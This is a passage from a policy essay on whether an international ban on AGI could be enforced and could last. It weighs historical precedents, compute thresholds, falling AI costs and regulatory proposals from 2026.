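The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals met the most conditions and worked best. It also held after a violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

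A ban is easier to break when violations are hard to see, as happened with biological weapons. The 1972 convention banning them provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed bad meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Korzekwa treats the programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider wrong. The ban survived partly because the weapons gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, so other countries didn't have to build their own. A secret AGI might give its owner such an advantage.

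In 1974, biologists paused certain recombinant DNA experiments because they feared new risks. They agreed on precautions the next year and relaxed them as the work proved safer than expected. The moratorium's success is good evidence that scientists can pause research, but not that they can stop it permanently.

Restraint can also reinforce itself. In the United States, safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, according to Korzekwa. Companies then built fewer plants and learned less about building them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed uncompetitive. But a taboo that depends on a few respected people can end quickly, as the one against geoengineering research did. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper in 2006 on cooling the planet with particles, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years.

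Six well-known cases may make restraint look rarer than it is. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out that people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the ones nobody built. For instance, the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, when people gave it up because of the risks. But governments gave up many of these projects partly because they cost too much or duplicated something they already had, so the projects are only partial evidence of restraint.

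### Whether decisive technologies are an exception

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize would accept most of these cases, because their rule is only that people cannot forgo decisive technologies. Drago in effect objects that this rule is circular, since Mechanize can decide afterwards which technologies were decisive. Nuclear weapons avoid that problem, because people judged how much advantage the weapons would give before they knew how many countries would build them.

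In the 1960s, strategists already thought nuclear weapons were decisive, and many feared that every country able to build them would. Lovely notes that most of the roughly three dozen nuclear programmes ended without a weapon, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The rule is therefore false as a claim about what each country will do.

Mechanize could answer that many of these countries had a substitute, the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and that the bomb existed anyway. That is fair, but it leaves very little evidence for the rule. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret before any international ban existed. In none of the six cases did the main powers try to stop a decisive technology before anyone had it, so Mechanize's rule is untested when applied to the whole world.

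### What favours a ban on AGI

AGI currently meets two of the seven conditions fairly well, scarce inputs and few capable actors. Training a leading AI system takes a huge number of specialised chips, and a handful of factories make nearly all of the best ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Few organisations could spend that much, and even fewer could do so secretly.

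Lovely therefore thinks governments could regulate AI through computing power. They could make cloud companies stop training runs that break the rules, and apply the rules only to developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single run. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Manufacturers would build some of the limits into the chips, much as they build security features into phones. Aguirre would still allow powerful AI tools, which could partly substitute for AGI.

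Visibility is a weaker advantage. A nuclear reactor under construction is easy to recognise, but Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would have to know both where the chips were and what they were doing.

They would also have to act before training finished. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which advocates a halt, and is not the Barnett of Mechanize.) The largest openly available models fit into about a terabyte, so a thief could carry one on a portable drive. Even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a rival country that no copy remained. In this respect a trained AGI would be like encryption software, which the US government could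 not recall once people had copied it.

### What works against it

The other conditions are much less favourable. AGI could become profitable quickly, and being the only one to have it could bring very large gains. States are rivals, so a country that stops alone may fall behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the paper estimates that the next developer would catch up in a couple of years.

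Stigma is also weak. The taboo on geoengineering formed while the field was small, whereas many researchers have already built careers in AI. Maas adds that developers found it easier to abandon technologies that would have taken years of work before earning anything, while AI earns money at every stage.

Grace's best argument for restraint is that if AGI's makers expected it to destroy them, they would have no more reason to build it than any other useless machine. Suppose a government values a controllable AGI at 100 and counts losing control of it as a loss of 1,000. Considering only those outcomes, it should build AGI if it thinks the chance of losing control is below about 9%, and refuse if it thinks the chance is higher. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, so modest differences of opinion could determine whether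 a government builds AGI.

That makes the number of capable actors critical. If each of 20 actors independently has a 10% chance of being optimistic enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one will is 88%. With two actors, it is 19%. A government that fears AGI may also build it if it expects a less careful rival to do so anyway, because refusing would not protect it from the rival's mistake. Agreement about the danger would help a ban a great deal, but each government would still need to know that the others were complying.

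### How falling costs erode a limit

Few actors can build leading AI systems today because doing so is expensive. This makes a prohibition easier to maintain, but the advantage may not last. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs would fall by a factor of 13⁵, or about 371,000, in five years, and a capability that costs $100 million now would cost about $269. A fixed spending limit of $100 million would still catch the largest projects, but almost anyone could afford the capability it once kept out of reach.

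This calculation needs correcting because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running AI, while Lovely's limit applies to training it. They also found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. For training, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that better methods cut the computing needed about three- or fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold, from estimates between twofold and 400-fold, and calls its own method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest overall figure, which depends on subjective weights.

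| Yearly fall in cost | What it measures | Cost after five years, starting at $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Training, low estimate | $412,000 |
| 4.7-fold | Running, two years after a level is first reached | $43,600 |
| 10-fold | Training, middle estimate | $1,000 |
| 13-fold | Running, average | $269 |
| 60-fold | Training, high estimate | 13 cents |

The training figures assume that the price of computing stays the same, so cheaper chips would reduce them further. The last row is probably unrealistic, since a trend this fast is unlikely to continue for five years. But even at the slowest rate, a project that costs $100 million today would become affordable for a small company.

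Regulators could limit spending on training runs to far less than AGI would cost. If AGI would take a $10 billion run and the limit is $1 million, costs would have to fall 10,000-fold before a permitted run could produce it. If costs fall by a factor of r each year, that would take ln(10,000)/ln(r) years, which is about 3.6 years when r is 13, 8.4 years when r is 3, and 50 years when r is 1.2. Slowing the research that makes AI cheaper would therefore matter more than choosing the right initial limit.

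A ban might do some of this slowing by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better methods mostly help the largest training runs, with much smaller gains for small developers. It also suggests that researchers need large runs to discover the improvements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers can use existing models to produce comparable ones with much less computing. A ban on training large models would leave developers with no new ones to copy this way. Current trends therefore probably overstate how fast costs would fall under a ban, though they are a good guide to what will happen while governments wait to impose one.

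Waiting also makes chips harder to track. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how countries might verify restraint, assumes that the world's computing power doubles every six months. After five years there would be about 1,000 times as much as today, so someone who hid a thousandth of it would have as much as the whole world has now.

### What people proposed by the end of 2026

The mildest proposals would only slow AI down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would address verification, but governments would still have to decide when to use them. Peter Barnett warns that nobody can reliably tell when restraint becomes impossible. Governments that wait for clear evidence of danger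 might therefore act too late.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block dangerous training. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable because large companies can afford inspections more easily than new competitors can. A critic who wants a halt could object that the waits are too short, since four of them before AGI would add only eight to twelve months.

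At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers could pass each limit only by showing they had adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily manipulate it. More fundamentally for the trajectory argument, a limit on exceeding human ability permits AI to match it, so the proposal could prevent superintelligence forever and still allow AGI.

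Any lasting restraint would need the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Neither commitment would stop anyone from building AGI, and countries cannot verify terms that nobody has written down. The talks still matter because countries that distrust each other can agree to inspections. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor their nuclear sites.

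Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, have drafted the most detailed proposal for a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, and would disrupt forbidden projects if necessary.

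The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. It mainly targets superintelligence, but it is meant to start before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues admit that it would sacrifice useful technology, impose costs on industry, expose secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also accept that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. The draft would handle falling costs better than a spending limit does, because it restricts research and lets the coalition change the thresholds. But policing research means monitoring what people think about and publish, which is much harder than counting chips.

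The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wants an outright prohibition. In *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he objects to warnings based on estimates of risk, because supporters of AI can always answer with equally speculative benefits. He argues instead that creating a machine with a humanlike mind would be wrong however useful it might be, just as people consider it wrong to create human-animal hybrids. This reason would still apply if engineers made AI safe. But it depends on a moral judgement that many people reject, and it would apply less clearly to an AGI that had no experiences, because Hoel's concern is partly with conscious machines.

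| Proposal | What it seeks | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Means of delay | No condition set |
| Amodei's plan | Delay, with power to block dangerous training | The waiting period ends and the government doesn't object |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Conditional halt above human level | Developers show adequate safeguards |
| US-China talks | No agreed delay or halt | Not applicable |
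| Aguirre's caps | Conditional halt | People learn to build and govern AGI safely |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Conditional halt | Developers can build superintelligence safely |
| Hoel's prohibition | Permanent halt | Nothing |

Only Hoel's proposal directly opposes the claim that AGI will come eventually. The others could succeed completely, and people could still build AGI. Some of their supporters would count that as the best outcome, provided AGI came late enough to be safe.

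### Whether a ban could last for centuries

A limit on computing power probably can't support a permanent ban by itself. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, which would cost roughly $350 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If engineers came close to that efficiency, an illegal AGI project could fit in a house. The authorities would then have to monitor ordinary computers, suppress the knowledge of how to build AGI, or rely on people not wanting to build it.

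A world authority could do the first two more easily than separate states could. The closest historical proposal is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the lesson that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A ban on AGI could face the same objection from any country that was behind when the ban began.

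A strong government without outside rivals can hold back a technology for a long time. Maas cites Japan's Tokugawa shogunate, which restricted firearms for about 250 years. Japan's isolation ended in the 1850s, when American warships arrived with much better guns. A world authority would have no outside rivals, but it could still lose a civil war or reverse the ban. It would also control the chips and experts needed to build AGI, so nobody could easily stop its leaders from building one for themselves.

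Enforcing a prohibition could do severe harm, because an authority able to search every computer for forbidden research could also search for political opposition. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of turning into a tyranny that nobody could remove, the chance of this happening would be about 10% within a century and 39% within 500 years. Someone who thinks AGI would probably kill everyone might accept that risk, but someone who thinks it is only moderately dangerous should not, especially since a temporary halt might give people time to make AGI safe.

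Grace points out that people often coordinate without a central authority. For example, hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in public, although no government forbids it and some people think they look better. Similarly, separate states could maintain a ban on AGI if each one watched the others and most people considered the project shameful or suicidal. This would avoid giving one body so much power. But the norm against Victorian clothes survives occasional violations, and people gain little by breaking it. A norm against AGI would need to be much stronger, unless people remained convinced that AGI would harm whoever built it.

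Each generation would have to renew that conviction. If a generation lasts 30 years and each has a 95% chance of keeping the ban, the ban has about a 60% chance of lasting 300 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 3,000. If the risk of abandoning it were instead 5% in the first generation and halved in each later one, the ban would have about a 90% chance of never ending.

The risk could shrink if people were brought up to refuse AGI, so that each generation found the idea stranger than the last. Falling costs would push the other way, since more people could break the ban each century, and a single lapse could be enough. Renewing the ban through upbringing could therefore do what a world authority is supposed to do, with much less danger of tyranny, but only if attitudes hardened faster than the technology became easier. Nobody has shown this to be impossible, although the trajectory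 argument requires it to be. There is also no example of people keeping up such a refusal for even a few centuries when breaking it would have brought a quick and overwhelming advantage.
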